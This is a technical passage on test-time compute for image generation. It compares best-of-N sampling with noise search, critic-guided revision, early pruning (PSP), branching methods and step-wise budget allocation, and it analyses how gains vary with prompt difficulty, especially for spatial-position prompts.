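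To choose $\lambda$, Bhatnagar ran the search on 87 development prompts. It returned a correct image for 56.3% of them at $\lambda=0.25$, 59.8% at 0.5, 58.6% at 0.75 and 54.0% at 1, where the search is the same as best-of-16. The last result was probably low by chance, because best-of-16 averaged 57.5% on the same prompts over all possible sets of 16 stored images. The true advantage of $\lambda=0.5$ over best-of-16 was therefore likely smaller than in this trial.

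On the 398 test prompts, the search with $\lambda=0.5$ was correct for 60.6%, compared with 58.8% for best-of-16. The 95% interval for the 1.8-point difference runs from −1.7 to +5.3, so there may be no real gain. When scored by one of the study's two automatic evaluators, a vision-language model, the search did 0.8 points worse than best-of-16. The experiment was not part of the study's pre-registered plan, although Bhatnagar fixed its design before generating the first image.

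The result was more promising on the 79 prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, where the search scored 48.1% and best-of-16 scored 40.3%. That difference of about six prompts accounts for nearly all of the overall gain, since the two methods were within about 0.3 points of each other on the other 319 prompts. Position prompts are hard for this model, which gets them right in only 16% of single draws. The result is compatible with Snell and colleagues' finding that hard questions benefit from a mixture, but six prompts are too few to show that the same is true here.

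Even the verifier found only a modest advantage in staying near a good noise. If a search has already drawn $n$ fresh noises, the chance that the next $m$ include a new best is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

With 12 fresh noises drawn and 4 to come, the chance of finding a new best is 25%. In Bhatnagar's search, the last four noises included a new best for 116 of the 398 prompts, or 29%. Bhatnagar concludes that the verifier is the main limit, because searching harder for images it scores highly doesn't produce many more correct ones.

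A user also can't save good noises from one prompt and start from them on the next, so each new prompt needs its own search. In Bhatnagar's data, the choice of noise explained only 0.2% of the variation across prompts in whether the base model's images were correct. The four noises that did best on training prompts succeeded 43.1% of the time on test prompts, compared with 41.0% for the others.

### Revising the image instead of the noise

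Zero-order search uses no information about what is wrong with an image. Having a vision-language model describe the mistakes and giving that description to the image generator is closer to how a language model revises its answer.

*Reflect-DiT* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) builds a system of this kind from SANA-1.0, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. The system generates an image, and a critic writes a short comment on it, for example stating how many objects there should be and how many there are. The generator then makes a new image, with up to three earlier images and their comments as extra input. This continues until the critic finds no more problems or the system has made 20 images.

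The original SANA-1.0 could not use such comments, so Li and colleagues trained it to do so. They generated 20 images for each of 6,000 prompts and used GenEval's object detector to find the mistakes. Each training example paired some wrong images and their comments with a correct image as the target. Snell and colleagues trained their revision model in much the same way.

The table compares GenEval scores for the two ways of using 20 images, with prompt types ordered from easiest to hardest for the original model.

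| Prompt type | One image | Best of 20 | Reflect-DiT, up to 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Colour | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two objects | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Counting | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Position | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Revision made no useful difference on the two easiest prompt types and had its largest lead, 12 points, on position. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, found that revision alone did best on easy questions. But the easiest image prompts left almost nothing to improve, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

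Revision might help with positions partly because it changes which images the generator is likely to make. Drawing fresh noises doesn't change the odds on each draw, so a model that nearly always puts the cup on the wrong side will keep doing so. A comment about the mistake can make the right arrangement more likely on the next attempt.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. Best-of-20 used the original generator, while Reflect-DiT's generator had extra training on images that passed GenEval's detector. That training could have improved its images even without a critic. The critic also learned from the same detector that GenEval uses for grading, so its comments were probably more reliable on this benchmark than they would be elsewhere.

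Li and colleagues also point out that their score of 0.81 was higher than the 0.80 then reported for SANA 1.5 with 2,048 images per prompt. But Xie and colleagues have since reported 0.96 for a search of that size.

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) combines a critic with a model that edits images. Editing can change a misplaced object and leave the rest of the picture alone. Jaiswal and colleagues report better results than parallel sampling with several leading models, including Qwen-Image and Nano-Banana, and human judges confirmed the improvement. Bhatnagar cites the work for its advantage on spatial prompts. The results make it less likely that the gains from revision depend entirely on Reflect-DiT's special training.

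An edit can also damage an image that was already correct, so a user should keep every version and use a verifier to choose among them at the end, as Snell and colleagues did with revised answers. Revision, like other searches that work in rounds, takes longer than best-of-N on a system with spare capacity.

### Estimating which way to move

Zero-order search uses only the best neighbour in each round and discards information from the others about which direction to take. One alternative is to calculate how the verifier's score would change with each number in the noise and move in the direction that raises the score fastest. Ma and colleagues tried this on ImageNet. The method improved faster at first, but each iteration took about three times as much compute and needed more memory, and the method had no significant advantage at larger budgets.

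Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*, estimate a direction without gradients. Their method, RTS, starts with a round of random neighbours around a base noise $s$. If $R$ is the verifier's score and $w_i$ is the direction from the base to neighbour $m_i$, the estimate is

$$g\propto\sum_i\big[R(m_i)-R(s)\big]\,w_i$$

Directions have positive weights if they raised the score and negative weights if they lowered it, so poor neighbours are informative too. The next round draws new neighbours around the same base, biased towards $g$. The best of these becomes the new base if it beats the current one; otherwise, the search starts again from a fresh random noise. With a stochastic sampler, RTS also refines the noise at a few intermediate steps, where the sampling trajectory bends most sharply.

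Dai and colleagues report that RTS improved GenEval scores by 20.7% on Stable Diffusion 3, 15.6% on FLUX and 12.2% on Qwen-Image. These gains show that the whole method works, but not how much the estimated direction contributes. Plain best-of-20 raised SANA-1.0's score by 21% in Li and colleagues' experiment, though with a different model and verifier. Any single estimate of the direction is also rough, because a handful of neighbours covers very few of the possible directions in such a large space.

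### When to refine and when to start again

A local search can reach a noise that scores higher than everything near it but lower than some noises elsewhere. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines local search with methods that explore more widely. The restart rule in RTS has a similar purpose.

However, a round may bring no improvement because the pivot is already good. In the normal model above with $r=0.8$, four neighbours of an average pivot all fail to beat it 6% of the time, compared with 40% for a pivot 2.5 standard deviations above average. A rule that restarts after every failed round will abandon excellent pivots more often than average ones, so the search should always keep the best image found so far.

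A better sign of being stuck is a score that has stopped rising and is below what the same number of fresh noises would probably have reached. Suppose the first eight images for a prompt have an average ImageReward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected best score from 16 fresh images is then about $0.9+0.3\times1.77$, or 1.43. If a search has used 16 images and has been stuck at 1.2 for several rounds, it should go back to fresh noises. If it is at 1.6, the lack of progress is no reason for concern. Eight images give only a rough estimate, so small differences from the expected score mean little.

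Looking at the pictures can also reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. If every new pivot has the cup on the same wrong side of the plate, the steps are probably too small to change the layout. If the verifier's score keeps rising while the mistake remains, the score probably doesn't reflect the mistake, and neither larger steps nor fresh noises will help much.

Someone processing many prompts can test refinement by counting how often each round produces a new best and comparing this with $m/(n+m)$, the rate expected from drawing $m$ fresh noises after $n$ earlier ones. If refinement doesn't beat that rate, best-of-N is the better choice.

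Best-of-N is a sensible default for most prompts. Refining a noise is worth trying when a first batch has produced one clearly better candidate, or when a large collection needs to stay varied. On prompts about positions, fresh draws often repeat the same mistake. Pairing a critic with a generator or editor that can act on its comments looks more promising for these prompts than searching around one noise.

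## Selecting among unfinished images during denoising

Best-of-N and zero-order search finish every image before scoring it, so they use most of their compute on images they discard. In language models, Snell and colleagues' beam search saved some of this compute by dropping weak answers after a few steps. It beat best-of-N at small compute budgets but often fell behind at large ones. A diffusion search can also drop candidates early if the verifier can identify the weak ones from half-finished images.

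### Scoring an image before it is finished

During denoising, the verifier scores the predicted clean image. This takes no extra runs of the diffusion model, but the system has to decode the prediction into pixels and run the verifier.

Early predictions can mislead a verifier because they average over many possible images. Suppose that a prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate, and that a noisy state could still lead to a cup on either side. The prediction may then show two faint cups, which no finished image will contain. If $r$ is the verifier's score, the search needs the average score of the images that could follow from the state $x_t$, but it gets the score of their average, and in general

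$$r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big)\neq\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\mid x_t\big]$$

With a deterministic sampler, each state leads to only one image, but a one-step prediction of that image doesn't match it, so early scores are unreliable. Verifiers trained on finished images add further errors, such as the preference for cartoonish predictions that Yu and colleagues found.

How much this matters depends on how early the search makes its choices. Guimarães and Perona (2026) measured it in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, using three versions of Stable Diffusion with ImageReward as the verifier. When they cut eight candidates to four after 25% of the steps, the one that would have scored highest when finished survived about 80% of the time. When they cut four to two at the halfway point, it survived about 90% of the time. A random choice would keep it 50%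 of the time in both cases. Losing the best candidate usually did little harm because one of the survivors was nearly as good. Each cut lowered ImageReward by about 0.01 points on average, but by more on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest of the three models.

How well early scores predict final scores also depends on the verifier. ImageReward and HPSv2 both model human preferences, but at most stages of denoising, ImageReward's early scores predicted its own final scores better than HPSv2's early scores did for HPSv2. A user should therefore test a verifier on unfinished images before relying on it for early decisions.

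### Pruning, with a budget of 16 images

Guimarães and Perona propose Progressive Seed Pruning (PSP), which only discards candidates. It starts with twice as many noises as best-of-N could finish with the same compute. After a quarter of the steps it keeps the higher-scoring half, and at the midpoint it halves the group again. It then finishes the remaining candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

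Suppose that a model takes 64 steps per image and the user can afford 16 full images, which is 1,024 function evaluations if each step takes one. PSP would spend them like this:

| Part of denoising | Candidates | Steps for each | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 32 | 16 | 512 |
| Second quarter | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Second half | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| Total | | | 1,024 |

If the early scores never caused the search to discard the best image, it would return the same image as best-of-32 with half the computation. With normally distributed scores, the expected best is 2.07 standard deviations above average for 32 images and 1.77 for 16, so PSP can gain at most 0.30 standard deviations over best-of-16. The maximum gain from doubling the number of starting noises shrinks as the budget grows, from 0.39 standard deviations for a budget of four images to 0.25 for a budget of 64.

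The extra noises can matter more on prompts with a right-or-wrong check. If a model gets a prompt right in 5% of single draws, the chance of at least one correct image is 56% with 16 noises and 81% with 32. The search would still need to identify a correct candidate each time it discards unfinished images.

PSP also uses the verifier more often, scoring 56 images in the example (32, then 16, then 8) compared with 16 for best-of-N. A vision-language model that takes half a second per image would need 28 seconds instead of 8. With ImageReward, which is much lighter, and a budget of four images, PSP took 13% longer than best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% longer on the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and 5% longer on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Memory can be a bigger obstacle because PSP starts with so many candidates at once. Peak use on SDXL rose from 8.3 to 13.3 gibibytes.

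A user could start with even more noises and prune them sooner, though the earliest scores are the least reliable. Guimarães and Perona tested many such schedules, with up to 16 starting noises and the same compute as generating four images, and found little or no improvement over the default. Because the sampler was deterministic, they could generate the images once, store the verifier's score at every step and replay the pruning decisions for each schedule. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, computing the scores for 100 prompts took 39 hours on one H200, a data-centre processor, and the replays took another 40 minutes without one.

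PSP can also choose among rewrites of a prompt, with every image started from the same noise. With 24 rewrites per prompt to choose from, it scored 53.3% on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 51.2% for best-of-4 over the same kind of rewrites. Searching over noises with the original prompt scored higher, at 57.4%.

### Replacing weak candidates with new branches

Pruning leaves the search with fewer and fewer candidates. Other methods replace the weak ones with new branches from the strong ones, which requires fresh randomness partway through denoising. Ma and colleagues' search over paths gets this randomness by adding noise back:

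1. Draw N initial noises and denoise them with an ODE sampler to some intermediate noise level.
2. Make several copies of each state and add different noise to each copy, which takes it back to an earlier stage.
3. Denoise the copies to a later stage than the one where step 2 began, score their predicted clean images, and keep the top N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images are finished, then return the best one.

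Each round has to repeat some denoising. If a round adds five steps' worth of noise and then removes ten, half of its evaluations only remove the noise it just added. On DrawBench with FLUX.1-dev, Ma and colleagues found that best-of-N still did better in some respects, and they attributed this to the search being local.

An SDE sampler adds noise at every step, so identical copies drift apart without any renoising. Feynman-Kac steering, or FK-Steering, relies on this. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues introduced it in *A General Framework for Inference-Time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025). The search denoises a fixed number of candidates, called particles, in parallel. At a few preset points it draws a new group of the same size from the current one, at random and with replacement. In the version that Guimarães and Perona tested, the chance of drawing particle $i$ is proportional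 to

$$e^{\lambda s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the particle's highest score so far and $\lambda=10$. A particle whose score is 0.2 higher than another's therefore gets about seven times as many copies on average. Some particles end up with several copies and others with none.

The breadth-first search that Zhang and colleagues propose replaces the random draw with a calculation. Candidate $i$, with score $f_i$, gets

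$$n_i=\text{Round}\left(K\,\frac{f_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j f_j^{\tau}}\right)$$

branches, where $K$ is the number of places and a larger $\tau$ favours high scores more strongly. With four places, $\tau=2$ and scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the candidates get 2, 1, 1 and 0 branches. This closely resembles REBASE, the language-model search that spreads its budget more evenly than beam search. For ODE samplers, where extra branches would be identical, Zhang and colleagues cap each candidate at one branch. The search then becomes a form of pruning.

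Their depth-first search works on one image at a time. If the predicted clean image scores below the threshold for the current denoising stage, the search adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again, up to a set number of times.

Zhang and colleagues compared depth-first search with best-of-N using SSD-1B, a distilled version of SDXL. They tested both on five categories of T2I-CompBench, with 300 prompts in each. Depth-first search reached the same scores with up to half the computation. However, the verifiers were the benchmark's own evaluators, so the result applies to nearly perfect verifiers.

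They tested breadth-first search on ImageNet, using it to steer a model that takes no class label towards a chosen class. One classifier's gradients guided the images, a second classifier selected which to keep, and a third evaluated the results. Both versions of the search, pruning and branching, used computation more efficiently than best-of-N. Pruning worked better at small budgets and branching at larger ones. Snell and colleagues also found that the best method changed with budget, but the change they saw was different. Using separate classifiers for guidance and selection also helped. With best-of-N and eight candidates, it produced the right class 49.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% when one classifier did both. These figures are averages over only two classes.

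### Which methods beat best-of-4

Guimarães and Perona ran the widest comparison, giving each method about as much computation as it takes to generate four full images. They used ImageReward as the verifier throughout and GenEval's object detector as a separate evaluator. The table shows GenEval scores as percentages.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
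| One image | 43.4 | 52.9 | 71.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 74.7 |
| PSP | 57.4 | 64.5 | 74.7 |
| Breadth-first search with branching | 56.4 | 63.6 | 74.7 |
| FK-Steering | 53.1 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Rollover budget forcing | 52.0 | 61.8 | 73.8 |
| DSearch | 50.6 | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| ε-greedy search | 47.8 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

DSearch is a form of beam search, so it is the closest counterpart here to the method Snell and colleagues tested. Rollover budget forcing, from Kim and colleagues, moves to the next step as soon as it finds an improvement and saves the unused evaluations for later steps. The ε-greedy search, described below, tries several noises at each step.

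Only PSP and breadth-first search beat best-of-4 on the two older models, and nothing beat it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. DSearch, the beam search, did worse than best-of-4 on all three, so it doesn't show the advantage that beam search has at small budgets in language models. Methods that mainly use early scores to consider more starting noises do show that advantage on some diffusion models.

Human raters gave a similar ranking. Three people looked at each image and said whether it matched its prompt, and the majority decided.

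| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 43.1% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 59.4% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| PSP | 62.4% | 71.3% | 84.1% |
| FK-Steering | 56.9% | 67.6% | 83.7% |
| DSearch | 51.4% | 64.9% | 82.4% |

Each percentage comes from 553 images, so PSP's lead over best-of-4 is about 17 images on each of the two older models and about 6 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. But PSP came first with all three models, and when HPSv2 was the verifier, it also beat best-of-4 on GenEval with all three, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

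Some of the weaker results look like over-optimisation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSearch averaged 0.78 on ImageReward, compared with 0.66 for best-of-4, but its images matched their prompts less often according to both GenEval and the human raters. On SDXL, FK-Steering and DSearch both scored higher than best-of-4 on ImageReward but lower on GenEval and in the human ratings.

The samplers may also be responsible. PSP and best-of-N used deterministic samplers, while the branching methods needed stochastic ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the built-in stochastic setting gave poor results, so Guimarães and Perona added a much smaller amount of noise that didn't lower the quality of ordinary images. With so little noise, branches from the same state are less likely to become different images. The comparison therefore tests each search together with its sampler, and branching methods might do better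 on a model that works well with an SDE sampler. PSP's own developers also ran the comparison and chose the settings for the other methods.

PSP is less useful when the user cares most about fine detail, which appears too late in denoising for early scores to predict it well. On SDXL, PSP's images scored lower than those of DSearch and rollover budget forcing on HPSv2, which partly reflects aesthetics.

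### Searching over the noise at every step

Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, follow a single image and try to improve the noise that a stochastic sampler adds to it at each step. Their ε-greedy search works like this:

1. Draw a random noise as the pivot.
2. Draw four candidates. Each has a 40% chance of being a fresh noise and otherwise lies close to the pivot.
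3. Predict the clean image that each candidate would lead to, and make the highest-scoring candidate the new pivot.
4. After 20 rounds of steps 2 and 3, take the denoising step with the current pivot and start again at the next step.

The name comes from ε, the 40% chance of drawing a fresh noise. Without it, the method would be zero-order search applied at every step. The fresh draws let the search escape a poor pivot. In tests on a small ImageNet model, a classifier gave the right class an average probability of 0.63 without fresh draws and 0.99 with them.

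Best-of-4 reached only 0.55, but it used 72 function evaluations, while ε-greedy search used 1,440, enough for 80 full images. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 results have the same imbalance in compute.

| Method | Computation, in full images | CLIP similarity to the prompt | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1 | 0.246 | 0.480 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.267 | 0.516 |
| Beam search | 8 | 0.268 | 0.498 |
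| ε-greedy search | 80 | 0.297 | 0.711 |

Fitting a normal distribution to the first two rows gives a rough estimate of how best-of-N would perform with the same computation. For best-of-80, it predicts a CLIP similarity of about 0.297, the same as for ε-greedy search, but a brightness of only 0.57, well below the 0.71 for ε-greedy search. Searching at every step may therefore be very effective at changing a simple property of the whole image but no better than best-of-N at following a prompt. The baseline was also weaker than usual because all four of its trajectories began from the same initial noise and differed only in the noise added later.

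Beam search used twice as much computation as best-of-4, but similarity barely improved and brightness fell. Ramesh and Mardani point out that the noise with the highest score at one step can lead to a worse image later. For the same reason, ε-greedy search didn't always improve when they gave it more candidates per step.

In all of these experiments, the verifier that guided the search also scored the results. When Ramesh and Mardani let candidates lie too far from the pivot, the search sometimes maximised brightness by producing completely white images. In Guimarães and Perona's comparison, which used a separate evaluator, ε-greedy search did worse than best-of-4 on all three models. But the search ran only two rounds of two candidates at each step, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with 20 rounds.

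Not every step needs so many rounds. Ramesh and Mardani kept 20 rounds at intermediate noise levels and used one elsewhere. This cut the number of evaluations by more than half and changed the scores by at most 0.04.

### How many candidates to try at each step

In September 2026, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, worked out how such a search should divide its budget between steps. At step $t$, the search tries $K_t$ noises and keeps the one whose predicted clean image scores highest. If the sampler adds only a little noise at each step, the candidates' scores are close to normally distributed. The expected gain over a single candidate is then approximately

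$$\sigma_t\,E(K_t)$$

where $E(K)$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The sensitivity $\sigma_t$ is roughly the standard deviation of the scores at that step. It is large when the sampler adds a lot of noise there and when the verifier's score responds strongly to small changes in the image.

With $B$ evaluations for $T$ steps, the problem is to choose the $K_t$ that maximise

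$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t\,E(K_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^{T}K_t=B,\quad K_t\ge 1$$

The solution is to give every step one candidate, then assign the rest one at a time to whichever step gains most from another. At step $t$, a second candidate adds $0.56\,\sigma_t$, a third adds $0.28\,\sigma_t$ and a fourth adds $0.18\,\sigma_t$. Because of these diminishing returns, a sensitive step gets more candidates but not the whole budget.

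As an example, take four steps with sensitivities of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a budget of 12 evaluations.

| Step | Sensitivity | Value of the 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th candidates | Candidates in the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.26, 1.13, 0.73, 0.53 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1.13, 0.56, 0.37, 0.27 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0.56, 0.28, 0.18, 0.13 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0.56, 0.28, 0.18, 0.13 | 2 |

The total expected gain is 7.5, compared with 6.8 for three candidates at every step. Step A is four times as sensitive as step C but gets only two and a half times as many candidates. If all the sensitivities were equal, an even split would be best.

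The rule needs to know the sensitivities in advance, and they differ between prompts. Cao and colleagues proved that no policy can adapt to them perfectly while it runs. For example, two prompts may look identical in the first half of denoising, but in the second half extra candidates are worthless for the first prompt and twice as valuable as before for the second. A search that uses its budget early does badly on the second prompt, and a search that saves it does badly on the first.

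The GAINS algorithm plans how many candidates to try at each denoising step, then adjusts the plan slightly during each search. To make the plan, it tries the same number of candidates at every step on a small set of examples and finds the steps where extra candidates tend to help. These were mostly early steps for Stable Diffusion and middle steps for the ImageNet model. During a real search, GAINS stops early at a step if recent candidates have brought little improvement and the scores vary little. It can then use the saved evaluations at later steps.

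Cao and colleagues compared GAINS with an even allocation, using ε-greedy search with both. GAINS reached the same quality with 20 to 50% fewer evaluations. On the ImageNet model, it raised brightness from 0.951 to 0.989 with a budget equal to 32 full images, which was higher than an even allocation achieved with 64. On Stable Diffusion, the gain from 0.703 to 0.725 was less certain, because individual runs varied by about 0.05 and each method had only 20 runs.

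These experiments measured only brightness and how well the image compresses, and again the verifier was also the evaluator. They also didn't include best-of-N. The allocation rule can help a user improve a search that follows one image from step to step, but finishing several independent images might still work better. Cao and colleagues describe best-of-N as the special case with all the extra candidates at the first step. But in that case selection happens after one step, when the score is least reliable, whereas in ordinary best-of-N it happens after every image is finished.

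### Image models that can reuse their beginnings

Riise and colleagues argue that beam search suits token-based image models much better than diffusion models, because with token-based models it can keep a promising coarse image and try several continuations. With beam search, the 2-billion-parameter Infinity-2B outperformed the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev across benchmarks.

The search used 1,365 function evaluations to score 195 images, while the same number of evaluations would produce only 105 independent ones. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, going from 105 images to 195 would raise the expected best score by only 0.2 standard deviations. Images that share a beginning are also more alike, so 195 of them vary less than 195 independent ones. Most of any further benefit has to come from choosing good beginnings to continue.

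Counting function evaluations also overstates how much computation reuse saves. The coarse scales contain few tokens compared with the fine scales, so a search that shares the coarse scales saves little computation. In a diffusion model, by contrast, every step processes the full-size array, so early steps take as much computation as late ones.

Infinity-2B may also have gained more because its images vary more in quality. Choosing the best of 54 images raised its average aesthetic score by 0.86, while choosing the best of 96 raised FLUX.1-dev's by 0.59 in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Both searches generated every image from scratch. If the two aesthetic scores are comparable, scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.38 for Infinity-2B and 0.24 for FLUX.1-dev.

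The results are good evidence that beam search works on Infinity-2B, but weaker evidence that discrete tokens are the reason, because the two models also differ in size, training and architecture. The study also predates PSP, which lets diffusion models benefit from early pruning without branching. A more direct test would compare how much each kind of model gains from its best early-selection method over its best-of-N, at equal running time and with a separate evaluator.

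### Whether best-of-N catches up at large budgets

None of the diffusion studies above settles whether best-of-N catches up at large budgets, as it did in Snell and colleagues' experiments. Guimarães and Perona compared PSP with best-of-N at up to 16 images, and PSP stayed ahead throughout, but they measured this with ImageReward, which was also the verifier. Their GenEval scores and human ratings cover only the four-image budget. Zhang and colleagues used a separate evaluator and found breadth-first search more efficient than best-of-N, but they tested only two ImageNet classes. Ma and colleagues compared best-of-N with search over paths at only one budget, so their results can't show whether the order changes between small and large budgets.

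There is some reason to expect a reversal for methods that choose at many steps. Best-of-N can raise the probability of an output that the verifier overrates to at most N times its probability in a single draw. PSP returns one of its 2N starting candidates, so its limit is 2N. A search that picks the better of two noises at each of ten steps can raise the probability by a factor of up to $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, and with 50 steps the limit is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Real searches stay far below these limits, but the calculation helps explain how a step-by-step search could produce white images that a model would almost never generate without search.

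For PSP, any reversal would probably be mild. If its early scores are accurate, PSP with a budget of N images gives nearly the same result as best-of-2N. It would then stay ahead as long as doubling the number of images still improved best-of-N. If adding images began to make the result worse, PSP would start to decline at a smaller budget than best-of-N, which could then overtake it.

A user can check this without running a separate search for every budget. With a deterministic sampler, the user only needs to finish 128 images for each of a few dozen prompts, store the verifier's scores at 25%, 50% and 100% of the steps, and grade every finished image with a separate evaluator. Replaying each method's choices from the stored scores then shows how PSP and best-of-N compare at every budget up to 64 images.

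## Dividing a budget between easy and hard prompts

Someone generating images for many prompts also has to decide how many images to generate for each one. Snell and colleagues found that, for maths questions, the answer depended on difficulty. Easy questions needed little search, harder ones gained more from guided search, and the hardest barely improved with any method. Testing this for images requires generating enough images per prompt to measure how often the model succeeds, and grading them reliably.

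### An experiment with 398 prompts

Bhatnagar used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate at least 32 images for each of 398 prompts, and 128 for each of the 156 hard ones. Of the 398 prompts, 258 describe difficult combinations of common objects, such as three books and four bottles. The other 140 involve less common objects, such as a crown to the right of a sunflower.

For comparison, Bhatnagar used single images from a version of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Their training used GenEval's object detector to score the model's images, then adjusted the model to make high-scoring images more likely. None of the difficult combinations appeared in the training prompts, and the detector can't recognise the less common objects. However, all the prompts follow GenEval's wording, which may favour the fine-tuned model.

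The verifier was a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that answered one yes/no question about whether an image showed the prompt. Two other programs evaluated the images. One was a different vision-language model that answered separate questions about objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other applied GenEval's rules to an object detector's output. An image counted as correct only if it passed both. Bhatnagar fixed the verifier, the budget of 16 images and the main test before generating any test images. Three people who didn't know which model had made an image also labelled a sample covering every prompt.

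With a single image per prompt, the base model was correct for 41.2% of prompts and the fine-tuned model for 68.0%. Best-of-16 raised the base model to 58.8%, still 9.3 points behind (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). With a perfect verifier, the base model would have caught up at about 7.5 images, its exchange rate. Judged by human labels, best-of-16 was only 5.5 points behind in one check and 6.5 in another. All of these figures are averages, and results varied widely between prompts.

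### How much each kind of prompt gains

The table lists the prompt types from easiest to hardest for the base model. It shows the percentage of correct images according to the two automatic evaluators.

| Prompt type | Prompts | One image | Best-of-16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 23 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| Two objects | 25 | 95.0 | 99.6 | 4.6 |
| Colour of one object | 26 | 86.9 | 93.2 | 6.3 |
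| Three objects | 60 | 74.3 | 91.5 | 17.2 |
| Counting one kind of object | 26 | 48.1 | 79.5 | 31.4 |
| Colours of two objects | 21 | 37.9 | 53.5 | 15.6 |
| Position | 19 | 22.0 | 58.6 | 36.6 |
| Colours of three objects | 60 | 15.1 | 24.7 | 9.6 |
| Colour and position | 60 | 14.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 |
| Five of one object | 18 | 12.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Counting two kinds of object | 60 | 9.9 | 35.4 | 25.5 |

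Gains depend on prompt difficulty. The three easiest prompt types gained at most 6 points because they had little room to improve, while every type with a success rate below 75% gained more. The pass@k formula predicts roughly this pattern. For a single prompt and a perfect verifier, it shows that going from one image to 16 helps most when a single image succeeds about 17% of the time.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences in gains, since prompts about the colours of three objects gained much less than other types with similar success rates. For 66.1% of these prompts, at least one of the 16 images was correct, but the verifier picked a correct one for only 24.7%. The evaluators were also strict about colours. People accepted 71.7% of the images selected for these prompts, so the prompts may be easier than the table suggests.

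Some individual prompts are nearly hopeless, although no type in the table is hopeless on average. The base model solved 365 of the 398 prompts within 128 tries. The fine-tuned model solved another 20 that the base model had missed. Bhatnagar raised the base model's limit to 1,024 tries on each of these 20, and it solved ten. The extra tries came to 17,920 images, or nearly nine hours on one A100. The same number of images would have given every prompt in the test another 45 tries.

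Eight of the ten prompts that remained unsolved combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. People checked only the images that the automatic evaluators had passed, so they may have missed a few successes. The result still supports the language-model finding that the hardest prompts gain little from search at any practical compute budget.

### Why positions are different

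In one of the human checks, a labeller looked through up to eight of the base model's images for each prompt, stopping at the first correct one. For the 319 prompts that don't ask for a position, the first three base images included a correct one 76.2% of the time, about as often as a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct (75.9%). For the 79 prompts that do ask for a position, eight base images included a correct one 51.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for one fine-tuned image.

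The same split appeared regardless of who chose the image. Human raters judged success, and the table shows the success rate of the chosen image from the base model minus that of a single image from the fine-tuned model, in percentage points.

| Who chose the base image | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter verifier, 16 images | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same verifier, repeated with new draws | +1.6 | −39.2 |
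| 38-billion-parameter verifier, 16 images | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect verifier, 8 images | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect verifier, 32 images | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The "perfect" verifier relied on the automatic evaluators' verdicts, which people sometimes disagreed with, so a person choosing from the same eight images could do better. Looking through a prompt's images one after another may also have made the labellers more generous to the base model. The rows aren't independent, since they share prompts and stored images, and nearly all the labels come from two people. But the gap on position prompts is far too large for these problems to explain.

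The average gap therefore depends on the share of position prompts in the test, which is about a fifth here. On a test with none, best-of-16 would look about as good as the fine-tuned model.

On position prompts, the base model's main problem is that it rarely produces a correct image. The automatic evaluators judged 16% of its single images correct. If every position prompt had that success rate, eight images would include a correct one 75% of the time. The labellers found one only 52% of the time, even though they were usually more lenient than the evaluators. Some position prompts must therefore be fairly easy, while others almost never succeed.

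Another experiment suggests why fresh noises help so little. On 33 prompts where fine-tuning had helped a lot, Bhatnagar ran the fine-tuned model for only the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the base model for the rest. This preserved 89% of the improvement, compared with only 30% when the base model went first. The early steps set the layout, and the base model apparently tends to start with the wrong one.

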